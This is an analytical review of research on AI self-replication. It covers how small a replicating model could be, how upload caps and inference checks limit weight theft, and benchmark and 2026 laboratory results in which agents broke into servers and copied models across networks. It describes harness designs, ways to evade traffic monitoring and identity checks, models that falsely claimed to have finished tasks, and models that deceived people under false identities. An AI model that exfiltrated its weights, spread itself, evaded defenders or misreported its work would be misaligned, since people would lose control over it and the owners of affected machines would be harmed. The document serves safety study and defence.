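All these costs fall as the model file gets smaller, so it matters whether a model that can replicate has a minimum size. In one sense it must, because for any ability that a test can measure, there is a shortest program that passes the test. An upper limit on that program's length is easy to find, and each smaller model that passes lowers it. A lower limit is much harder to find, because someone has to show that every shorter program fails.

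The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can calculate this length exactly, as *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) points out. With a time limit on each program, a defender could in principle test every program up to a certain length. But there are 2^8,000,000 different 1-megabyte files, so nobody could finish the search.

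#### How much a weight can store

A model can't memorise more information than its weights can hold, so one that reproduces a billion unpredictable bits must have at least a billion bits of weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves more specific bounds on the number of parameters that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, need to memorise a set of examples.

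Morris and colleagues measured how close real models come to this limit. They trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising them. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a memorised sequence in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. The researchers added data until this number stopped rising, at an average of about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits didn't increase how much the models memorised.

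Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examined small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model, and found up to 2 bits per weight. The second figure is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned sequences. Together, these results imply that a model with 9 billion weights could memorise between 0.9 and 4 GB, depending on its design and training. They don't show how many of those bits a particular skill needs.

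#### How far quantization can go

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that models trained on more text lost more quality when quantized after training. With very few bits, further training could make the quantized model worse. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding them does more damage. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also found that quality loss increased with training, based on snapshots of the Pythia models from throughout their training, quantized to 4, 3 and 2 bits.

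Developers can reduce this loss by training the model with low-precision weights from the start. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) gives a formula in which a model trained this way performs like a full-precision model with fewer weights. That equivalent number of weights falls smoothly as the bits per weight are reduced, so using fewer bits lowers ability much as removing weights does. However, the formula comes from models with only 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights.

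Quality can also collapse at a certain precision. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that this point depends on the number of layers, and that the network's design determines whether extra layers raise it. A well-designed transformer can need fewer bits per weight as it gets deeper. The experiments included GPT-2, an early language model, but not large transformers trained at low precision. The point of collapse is therefore not the same number of bits for every model. Even if it were, developers could shrink the file by using fewer weights.

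#### Knowledge and skill

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a model's skills and its knowledge of individual facts compress very differently. Better training can fit skills, such as reasoning or following instructions, into fewer weights. But a fact such as the year a particular university opened can't be worked out from general principles, so the model has to store it. Even if the year must lie within the last 500 years or so, storing it exactly takes about 9 bits.

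Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly by other measures. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used per token. This suggests that their knowledge is spread over all the weights, so discarding some weights to save memory would lose some knowledge.

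Li had an AI agent write much of the paper and its code, and the first version had serious errors. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. When they corrected both problems, Li's size estimates for the largest secret models fell from about 10 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion, and they considered even the new figures unreliable. But the finding that newer models don't know more facts for their size held up in every check they made. Li revised the paper in response.

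A replicator can avoid storing much of its knowledge in its weights by looking facts up. A 1,000-page technical manual is about 3 MB of plain text, less than a thousandth the size of a 4.5 GB model. The manual can stay on a disk or a website until the replicator needs it, whereas the processor has to read the active weights again for every token. This supports Guan and colleagues' claim that small models mainly lack information that a harness can supply.

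Looking things up has limits, because the model has to recognise what it is missing and understand what it finds. Thinking longer doesn't replace missing facts either. In Li's tests, letting models reason before answering added only about 2 percentage points, and nothing on the most obscure questions.

If a replicator had to memorise a million facts of 100 bits each, it would need 50 million weights, assuming each weight holds 2 bits of knowledge. Stored at 4 bits per weight, they would take up 25 MB, 1/180 the size of the 4.5 GB file. The rest of the file would hold language and skill, and nobody has proved how many bits those need. No proven lower bound on the size of a model that can replicate is close to the size of today's models. Small models currently fail at long tasks, but that is evidence about how people train them now. Model size is therefore a temporary barrier, even though some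 minimum must exist.

### Size as a defence for secret weights

The large size of model weights hinders self-replication and helps companies keep the weights secret. A stolen password or a page of source code can leave a network in a fraction of a second, but weights take longer. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that AI companies limit the total amount of data that can leave the servers running their models.

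A thief who controls the servers holding a 500 GB model can copy it out in about seven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 GB per day, the same theft takes at least 50 days. The cap doesn't depend on recognising the weights in the traffic, so the theorems about detection don't affect it. The barrier is conditional, because a device that the thief doesn't control has to enforce the cap, the cap has to cover every route out of the building, including storage drives, and someone has to notice the theft within the 50 days.

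Answers sent to customers count toward the same upload cap. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 10 GB is enough for about 2.5 billion tokens per day. A company that needs to send ten times as much has to raise the cap to 100 GB, and the theft then takes five days. A reply defending the proposal in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that the total data a company normally sends out is probably similar in size to its best model's weights. The method depends on this, because if normal traffic were a thousand times larger than the weights, a cap that allowed it would hardly slow a thief.

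Another commenter considered a slow leak of 128 bytes per customer session from a 640 GB model. Leaking the whole model would take about 40 years at 10 million sessions per month, and about five months at a billion sessions per month. A model's large size therefore protects it less as the company's business grows.

A company can tighten the limit by checking its own output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a way to estimate how likely it is that the claimed model honestly produced each token. A thief who hides data in the text has to change some of the tokens, so the check limits how much data can be hidden. If it left room for only a tenth of a bit per token, a service that sends out a billion tokens per day could leak 12.5 MB per day, and 500 GB would take about 110 years. The method assumes a thief has tampered with the software that runs the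 model. It doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

Compression eases all of these limits. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that thieves who only need to move a model, not run it while compressed, could shrink it by up to 16 times with little loss.

At least one company has adopted limits on outgoing bandwidth. In May 2025, Anthropic announced early controls of this kind as part of stricter security for its strongest model at the time. It aimed the security measures mainly at skilled non-state attackers. The research organisation RAND had concluded in 2024 that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. AI companies don't usually publish their bandwidth caps, so outsiders can't calculate how many days a cap would delay the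 copying of a model's weights.

### Whether anyone would notice the traffic

A model's size might also expose it after it starts to spread. Jamieson O'Reilly objected that sending 100 GB to every newly captured machine would be too noticeable on a company network. Futurism reports that he compared it to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made a similar point about hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored network. In October 2026, sceptics were still arguing that models are too large to move efficiently, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

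O'Reilly's figure was reasonable for the experiment he was discussing, in which Palisade Research had agents copy models with 27 billion and 122 billion weights. The larger one takes up 122 GB at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the two would take up about 14 GB and 61 GB.

A 100 Mbit/s line in constant use can carry about 1,080 GB per day. A 100 GB file would use 9% of that, and a 61 GB file about 6%. Either would stand out on an office network where most machines send very little. A 13 GB file would use 1.2%, and a 4.5 GB file, about as much data as two hours of high-definition video, would use 0.4%. Someone looking only at daily totals could easily miss a transfer of that size.

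However, defenders can watch more than total volume, because even an encrypted transfer reveals its timing, direction and destination address. It is normal for a TV box to receive 4.5 GB in an evening but not to send 4.5 GB to a stranger's computer, whereas a file server sends and receives that much all day. Smaller models therefore weaken the objection most on networks where machines already exchange large files, and least where each device has a narrow job and someone checks that it does nothing else.

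O'Reilly was talking about companies with at least a medium level of monitoring, but the cheap devices in Zhou and Freeman's study are mostly in homes, and very few households have anyone who checks for unusual uploads. An internet provider could look for them across all its customers, and blocking some might be enough to bring R below 1. But if the new machines download a published model from a public site, there is no unusual upload to find.

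For now, the models that are easiest to hide are also the least able to replicate, which supports O'Reilly's objection. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in Zhou and Freeman's tests, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A model with 30 billion weights fits in 15 GB at 4 bits per weight and takes 20 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. GLM-5.2, which did complete the sequence, takes up more than 1 TB and would need at least 22 hours at the same speed.

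## Tests of the separate skills that replication needs

Most of the evidence on AI replication comes from tests of separate skills, such as renting a server or starting a copy of a model. These tests are cheaper and safer than testing a complete replicator, and they show where an agent gets stuck. It is harder to infer from them how an agent would do on the whole sequence.

Suppose replication takes ten steps, an agent completes each one 90% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. The agent then succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 99% per step it would succeed about 90% of the time, and at 50% about once in a thousand attempts.

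Recovering from failures changes these figures a lot. If the agent notices half of its failures and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole chain 57%. If it notices every failure, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. A population of copies can also retry collectively. Guan and colleagues found that single attacks by their worm were fragile, but its copies kept returning to difficult machines until one attempt worked.

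The 35% also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. The agent would finish 90% of runs if all ten steps failed in the same tenth of runs, and none if each step failed in a different tenth. Ten separate scores of 90% are therefore compatible with any end-to-end success rate from 0 to 90%.

Real agents follow the simple formula only loosely. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal error for each minute a task would take a human. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues had measured a larger gap, of four to six times. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the risk appear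 to fall in the same way, and that repeated runs of the same tasks are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested whether success rates multiply as tasks get longer, using 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. Multiplying that rate gives an expected 33% on tasks four times as long (0.76⁴), but the model completed only 22%. The average across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a smaller drop than multiplying would give.

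A failed part doesn't settle the question either, because the agent may not need that part or may fail only in one particular harness.

### The first tests, in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than replication in the real world. They reasoned that any system able to replicate should manage most or all of the tasks, so failure would be evidence that a system could not replicate, though success would prove little. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and a person judged whether each agent had completed, partly completed or failed each task.

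The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to retraining a small model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but didn't overcome the difficulties that came up. One agent had to obtain the login details of a student who had agreed to take part. It researched a different person with the same name, and was later deterred by a security check at a web host. Another had to ensure its own program would restart after a crash. It guessed the program's location wrongly, then issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the program on the test machine had been the real one.

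Account checks were already an obstacle in 2023. The agents often failed to sign up for services such as email, so the researchers gave them ready-made accounts for most tasks to see what they could do without that obstacle.

The report also found that the public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful, not better at replication. The report's caution about extending its result to later models was therefore justified.

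### RepliBench and the trend since

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. (Its announcement also gives the total as 65 in one place.) The tasks cover the institute's four requirements. For example, an agent has to copy weights out past security measures of varying strength, sign up with a cloud provider, or set up a system for controlling a network of machines. In the task closest to full replication, the agent has to put a working copy of itself on other machines, and the testers check whether that copy can then do the same. All the tasks ran in a sealed environment that simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where possible.

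The AI Security Institute reported that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores count a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on average once in 15 attempts would pass such a task about half the time.

Whether ten tries is too generous depends on the consequences of a failure. A replicator can restart a broken download as often as it likes, but a bank that has rejected one forged passport may check the next application more carefully.

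Some models also failed because they didn't really try. The institute saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A low score in these cases doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

The institute has since tested newer models on 11 of the 20 families. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought these models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It described its tasks as simplified versions of the real ones.

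Performance also varied widely between the skills covered by the 60% figure. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The published results stop in the third quarter of 2025, so they cover models that are now about a year old.

The harness affects such results too. When AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for its separate tests of hacking skill, the same model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best harness reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. That would let a replicator on a slow machine make almost eight times as many attempts per day.

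### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, objected to testing skills separately and asked models to do the whole job of copying in one run. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they told two open-weight models to replicate themselves as a running instance "on the local device". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate, working copy in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in five of ten. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama did not work out how to copy itself, for example because it did not realise that a copy needs its own running model. In another failed trial, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

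Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Five successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

In March 2025 the same group tested 32 models, and 11 of them succeeded at least once, including one with 14 billion weights. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* contrasts these results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on separate replication skills and reported that the models had few of them. The paper argues that a full run uses the same skills as the separate tests, and that it is hard to tell why a developer's models failed if the developer doesn't publish its harness.

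Critics replied that the researchers had tested the easy part. The agent had a command line, its own files and a machine it was allowed to use, and it had to copy files, start programs and fix errors, which language models do well. The paper's definition supports the criticism, since it requires a copy only on "a target device which it has access to". The researchers ran the test on one physical server, in software containers, which behave like separate small computers. They counted a trial as successful if the copied model and agent answered queries, which doesn't show that the copy could spread further. Pan and colleagues did report examples of a copy making another copy, but no success rate.

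Copying is not always easy, however. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in Palisade Research's later tests, a model with 35 billion weights took full control of the target in 36% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but never produced a working copy. The setup of the target machines probably explains much of the difference from the Fudan results. The Fudan targets already had basic software installed, and an agent has more to work out on a machine that lacks it or has too little memory.

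The Fudan results show that by late 2024 an ordinary open-weight model could do every step of copying itself. The low scores in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests of the separate skills would have suggested that it could not.

### Getting into a machine

The Fudan group then tested a step that its earlier studies had left out, gaining control of other machines. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, gave 19 models the addresses of 300 test servers and asked them to gain control of each one. Every server ran one program with a known security flaw and either one or three programs with no known flaw. The models also received standard security tools, but no other information about the servers.

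Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, did best. Qwen2.5-72B, which had copied itself in nine of ten trials, came last. Adding two more safe programs to the servers reduced success only slightly. Success rates correlated with scores on a general test of ability, at 0.83 to 0.89.

A few details of the design make the top figure look higher than what a replicator would achieve:

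- Each model had three tries at each server, and one success was enough. The rate for a single try could therefore be as low as 23%, a third of 69.3%.
- Every server had a flaw that the researchers had checked they could exploit. If one machine in a hundred on a real network had such a flaw, and the agent could not tell which, even 69.3% would become 0.7%, and a copy would need about 144 targets to replace itself.
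- The servers had no active defences. Luo and colleagues note that real networks often have decoy machines and people or software that respond to an attack.

Other details suggest that the figures are too low. For the strongest models, poor tools and mistakes in using them caused more failures than weak reasoning, so better tools would probably raise the scores. One model also exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because its toolkit contained an attack for it.

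The agents only had to gain control of a server. They did not have to copy anything, stay on the machine or use it to reach another.

### Which skills fell and which resisted

The tests used different models and standards, so they show only roughly the order in which agents acquired these skills. Agents learned to copy themselves and use well-designed websites fairly early, but have been slower to acquire skills that depend on an institution's acceptance.

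| Skill | What the tests found | What held agents back |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model and harness to a machine already open to the agent | Up to 9 successes in 10 trials by December 2024 | Ability: larger models did better |
| Renting computers through a provider's website | A strength by April 2025, on simulated sites | Ability at first, then the provider's own checks |
| Getting into a server with a known flaw | 11% to 69% of servers, for models from 2024 and 2025 | Ability and tools, where the owner has not patched the flaw |
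| Copying out protected weights | Worked against simple security in 2025, not against more realistic defences | Mostly defender rules |
| Keeping copies running for long periods | Still weak in late 2025 | Ability in the tests, and removal by defenders outside them |
| Passing an identity check | Every model failed in April 2025 | Both |

#### Identity and payment checks

Banks and some companies that rent out computers must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). RepliBench tested whether an agent could pass such a check by supplying a photograph of a face and a matching identity card for an invented person. Every model failed, often because the card it drew was far too simple. The AI Security Institute expected scores to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. The barrier is temporary to the extent that it depends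 on the quality of a forged picture.

A company can also compare the name and document number with the issuing authority's records, and a better image generator is no help there if the person does not exist. This check is a conditional barrier, which holds as long as the company does the comparison and nobody lends or sells the agent a real identity. The institute made a similar point, writing that models would face significant barriers to the traditional financial system "without human enablers". In August 2026, ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported a UK agency's finding that models from two companies had adopted false identities and deceived people. Deceiving a person in conversation is different from matching an official record, but the finding suggests that getting a human helper may not be the hard part.

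The checks also cover only some routes to computing power. Anyone can create a Bitcoin wallet without showing identification, and the models tested in RepliBench were good at handling cryptocurrency payments. Some sellers of computing power ask for little identification, so a replicator turned away by a strict cloud provider can go to a laxer one. The checks' effectiveness therefore depends on the share of sellers that apply them.

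Earning the money is a separate problem. RepliBench's models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but real people have more reason to be suspicious. Even a replicator that can pay may lose every copy in an account when the provider closes that account. These obstacles don't affect a replicator that takes over other people's machines.

#### Staying on a machine

Persistence is harder to assess, because a short test can't show how long a copy would last. Models in the AI Security Institute's tests struggled to set up robust deployments from scratch, which is a matter of ability and should improve as models get better at long tasks. Outside a test, how long a copy lasts also depends on how quickly someone finds and removes it. The institute listed end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as work still to be done. RepliBench scores don't measure the removal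 rate d, so nobody can calculate R from them alone.

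## Laboratory networks where AI agents copied models to new servers

To spread, an AI agent has to break into a server, install a working model on it, and have that copy do the same to another server. The tests of separate skills did not connect these steps. Two studies in 2026 ran them in sequence on isolated networks. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published its study in May, and a team led from the University of Toronto published the other in June.

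### Palisade's tests against a single server

Most of Palisade's runs used two software containers on one computer with datacenter GPUs. One held the agent, its harness and the model files. The other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one flaw. In a single prompt, they told the agent to take control of the second container and install a working model there. They named the target but didn't describe the flaw. A run counted as a success if the new model answered queries, even if it couldn't attack anything itself.

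Four of the models were open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba, which copied their own weights. The others were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. These closed models run on their owners' servers, where an agent can't reach the weights, so Palisade left the files of Qwen3.5-122B on the starting machine for them to copy instead.

The table gives the results from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* against the first target. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

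| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Took full control | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 64% | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 81% | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 58% | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 36 | 100% | 2 (6%) |
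| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 of 43 | 100% | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 40 | 97% | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 of 50 | 96% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 of 127 | 91% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 82 | 94% | 12 (33%) |

Counting refusals as failures would lower some of these figures a lot. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 7% of all its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 15%. Leaving refusals out is reasonable in a test of ability, since anyone who holds an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. Refusals also varied widely by target. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none of 114 against a second, and 78% of 421 against a third. The researchers suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, had triggered many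 of the refusals.

The main obstacle for the closed models was installing a working copy, not taking control of the server. GPT-5 gained full control in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Opus 4 gained control in all 36 of its runs and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was no better at taking control, so the whole rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% came from better installation.

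Copying was the harder part in Palisade's experiment, although critics of the Fudan group's experiments had called it the easy part. It was probably harder because the agent had to move about 119 GB of weights to the target, install the software that runs them, and get that software working with the target's GPUs. When the open-weight models failed at this stage, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the agent filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Palisade had tried to keep the context window from filling by having the agent that broke in hand the installation to a new agent, but Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed at this handover more often than at any other point.

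The 27-billion-weight model scored higher than Qwen3.5-122B, but it was also from a newer generation and ran in a different harness, so the result doesn't show that smaller models replicate better. With so few runs, the true rates could also be anywhere from about 22% to 48% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger. The two models with 35 billion weights are easier to compare because they ran in the same harness and were one release apart. The newer one took control 81% of the time, compared with 36% for the older one.

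### Whether the copies could make copies

A copied model may answer queries but still be unable to attack the next server. To test this, Palisade saved the state of a server that an agent had taken over and used it as the starting point for an attack on a second target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 10 of 114 runs (9%). From the second server, it succeeded against a third target in 6 of 94 runs (6%), again excluding refusals.

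In most of these runs, Palisade's own software started the next attack. In a stricter version, the agent itself had to start the attack from the new machine. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. If the rates of 19%, 9% and 6% are independent, an agent that gets one try at each server completes all three about once in 900 attempts. A replicator that can retry does much better, so these rates alone don't keep R below 1.

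Palisade also ran one chain outside the containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene while the chain ran. The agent took over the American machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy, which did the same to the Finnish machine. The copy in Finland took over the Indian machine. Each target had a different security flaw, and the sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the chain there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

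The paper reports this chain as a single demonstration, without a success rate. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, the rate the same model achieved in the containers, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target, so no copy had to search for one. The chain does show that a copy installed by an agent can install another, which the Fudan experiments had only illustrated with examples. Shutting down one infected computer would then not be enough, as Min (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade also said that crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving within a region, but would make it much harder for authorities to shut the copies down.

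### Closed models did not copy themselves

The most widely reported figure, 81%, is for Opus 4.6 installing another developer's model. It is a good measure of how well a strong agent can install a large model on a new server, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can replicate, because the agent never had to get Opus's weights out of Anthropic's servers or find a machine able to run them. The substitution is reasonable for Palisade's purpose, which was to use closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. But it leaves untested the secrecy of the weights, a conditional barrier that holds as long as the developer keeps them from leaking. Palisade's results also don't contradict Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant whom Live Science interviewed, who thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because of the resources it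 needs.

The substitution also means that the copy is less capable than the agent that made it. Palisade published a simulator with the study, and The Decoder reports that, with the measured success rates and an unlimited supply of targets, an Opus agent led to 13,000 copies within twelve hours. That is about the number that results if every agent, including each copy, has an 81% chance of making a new copy every 45 minutes. But each copy would be Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time at best. If the original Opus agent succeeded 81% of the time and its copies 19%, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. Palisade described the simulator's result as an upper limit.

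The copies could instead keep calling Opus over the internet, but they would then be hosted-model replicators, and Anthropic could cut them all off.

In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent avoided copying 119 GB from the starting machine. Though nobody had suggested it, the agent recognised that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models.

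### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues gave their worm a larger and more varied set of targets. They built 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to imitate a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness. Some were well-known software flaws that criminals have used in real attacks, and others were mistakes such as default passwords or careless settings. The worm started on one extra machine, with no information about the network. It used an open-weight model from 2025, without further training, quantized to fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

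| Average per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines to which the worm copied itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the second share as 73.8% of the network, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. Its 61.8% figure for copies is a share of all 33 machines, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Using 33 as the base for both hardly changes the result.

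The copies formed up to seven generations, counting a copy of a copy as the second, and the average run reached about five. Because the worm could alter its own records, the researchers also inspected every machine from outside to confirm which ones it had reached.

The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but took full control in only 44%. These rates imply roughly 50 attempts per run, or one to two per machine. Once it had control, it copied itself 88% of the time. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

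#### Where the model ran

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install its model on captured machines with GPUs, but it did not do so in these 15 runs. Because the runs were simultaneous and the team had only 30 GPUs, it served the model from a shared pool outside the test network. Each copy sent its queries back through earlier copies to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. The paper describes the design as having no single point of failure, but in these runs, disconnecting the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

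The researchers separately tested the missing step, installing and running the model, on the five machines designated as GPU hosts. They gave the worm full control of these machines, so it only had to install its model, get it running and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). In 30 of the 32 attempts, it launched a copy that relied on the shared pool. If success at taking control and success at installing the model are independent, an attempt on a GPU machine would produce a new host for the model about 30% of the time (0.44 × 0.69).

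Both parts of the design therefore worked, but the study didn't include a population of copies that relied only on models it had installed itself. According to the paper, its spread times may be optimistic for a worm that starts with a single GPU machine and has to wait in line for it.

#### Weak machines that borrow from strong ones

In the intended arrangement, a copy on a machine without a GPU runs only the harness and sends its queries to a copy that has one. If that GPU machine disappears or is busy, the query goes to another machine with a GPU. The copies share what they have learned about the network, and each reserves a target before attacking it so that no two attack the same machine at once.

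In Palisade's experiments, every target needed GPUs with enough memory for the model, whereas in the Toronto design only a few machines need them and the copies can spread to many others that could never run the model. A few GPUs might be enough. The shared pool provided two per run on average, which could handle about ten queries at a time and supported around 20 copies at the end of the week. The copies spread slowly, however, with their number growing roughly linearly at first instead of exponentially, perhaps because more copies had to share the same two GPUs.

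A weak machine can borrow computing power from a strong one only while it can reach it, so a company that keeps its small devices on a separate network would prevent this. Borrowing also differs from running a small model on the weak machine itself.

### A better harness in place of a larger model

On their own, small models lose track of what they have already tried, attempt steps in the wrong order, and lack enough knowledge of unfamiliar software. Guan and colleagues built their harness to make up for these weaknesses.

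The harness divides an attack into stages and gives the model only the instructions and tools it needs for each one. The software checks that a stage is complete before the model can move on. Separate calls to the model make a plan, criticise it, carry out the next action and summarise the result. The harness stores findings and failed attempts outside the model so that they don't drop out of its context window. It also looks up technical information when the model needs it.

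The worm works out for itself how to get into each machine, but like an ordinary worm, it mostly follows fixed instructions to copy itself. The model kept making mistakes when it had to install the worm by writing every command itself, so the researchers wrote tools that package the worm, install its software and start it. The model had to step in only when these tools failed. The 88% success rate at copying therefore partly reflects software that people wrote in advance. Palisade's agents had general-purpose harnesses and had to work out more of the installation themselves, which may be one reason they failed at it more often.

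The evidence that the harness made the difference is indirect. Guan and colleagues mainly compare their results with earlier evaluations, which used different models, different tasks and simpler harnesses. A direct test would run the same small model in a plain harness, and a larger model in theirs. The model's ability also limited their results, since about two-thirds of the failed attempts to take control came from errors in what the model wrote after it had chosen a suitable approach. Palisade's comparison of the two 35-billion-weight models also suggests that the model matters, since the newer one did much better in an unchanged harness.

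A harness can therefore make up for some of a smaller model's disadvantage, though how much is unknown. It has to be built only once, since each new copy of the model gets the same harness, and its files are tiny compared with the weights.

### Flaws that became public after the model's training

A worm built on an AI model can exploit flaws discovered after the model's training ended, even though the model learned nothing about them in training. So an owner who has fixed only the older flaws is not safe from it. Guan and colleagues tested such a worm on three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, months after the model's release. The harness could look up public advisories, which describe newly discovered flaws, and other published information about them. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), a higher rate than its average for all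 machines.

The researchers had put the documents in the worm's library, so they tested whether it could use new information, not whether it could find it. For two of the three flaws, the library also contained published instructions for exploiting them, which is more help than a typical advisory gives. Still, a program with internet access can easily find a public document, so the model's training date is at most a weak barrier. Patching is what protects the machine, but attackers had exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure. For another, working attack code was public before most versions of Linux had a fix, so users of those versions could not have protected themselves by patching quickly.

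### Soft targets

Both designs removed obstacles that a replicator would meet outside a laboratory.

| Obstacle | Palisade | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a machine with a usable weakness | One planted, easy flaw per target, and the prompt named the target | At least one planted weakness on every machine, but the worm had to find the machines and the weaknesses |
| Active defenders | None | None, and every machine could reach every other |
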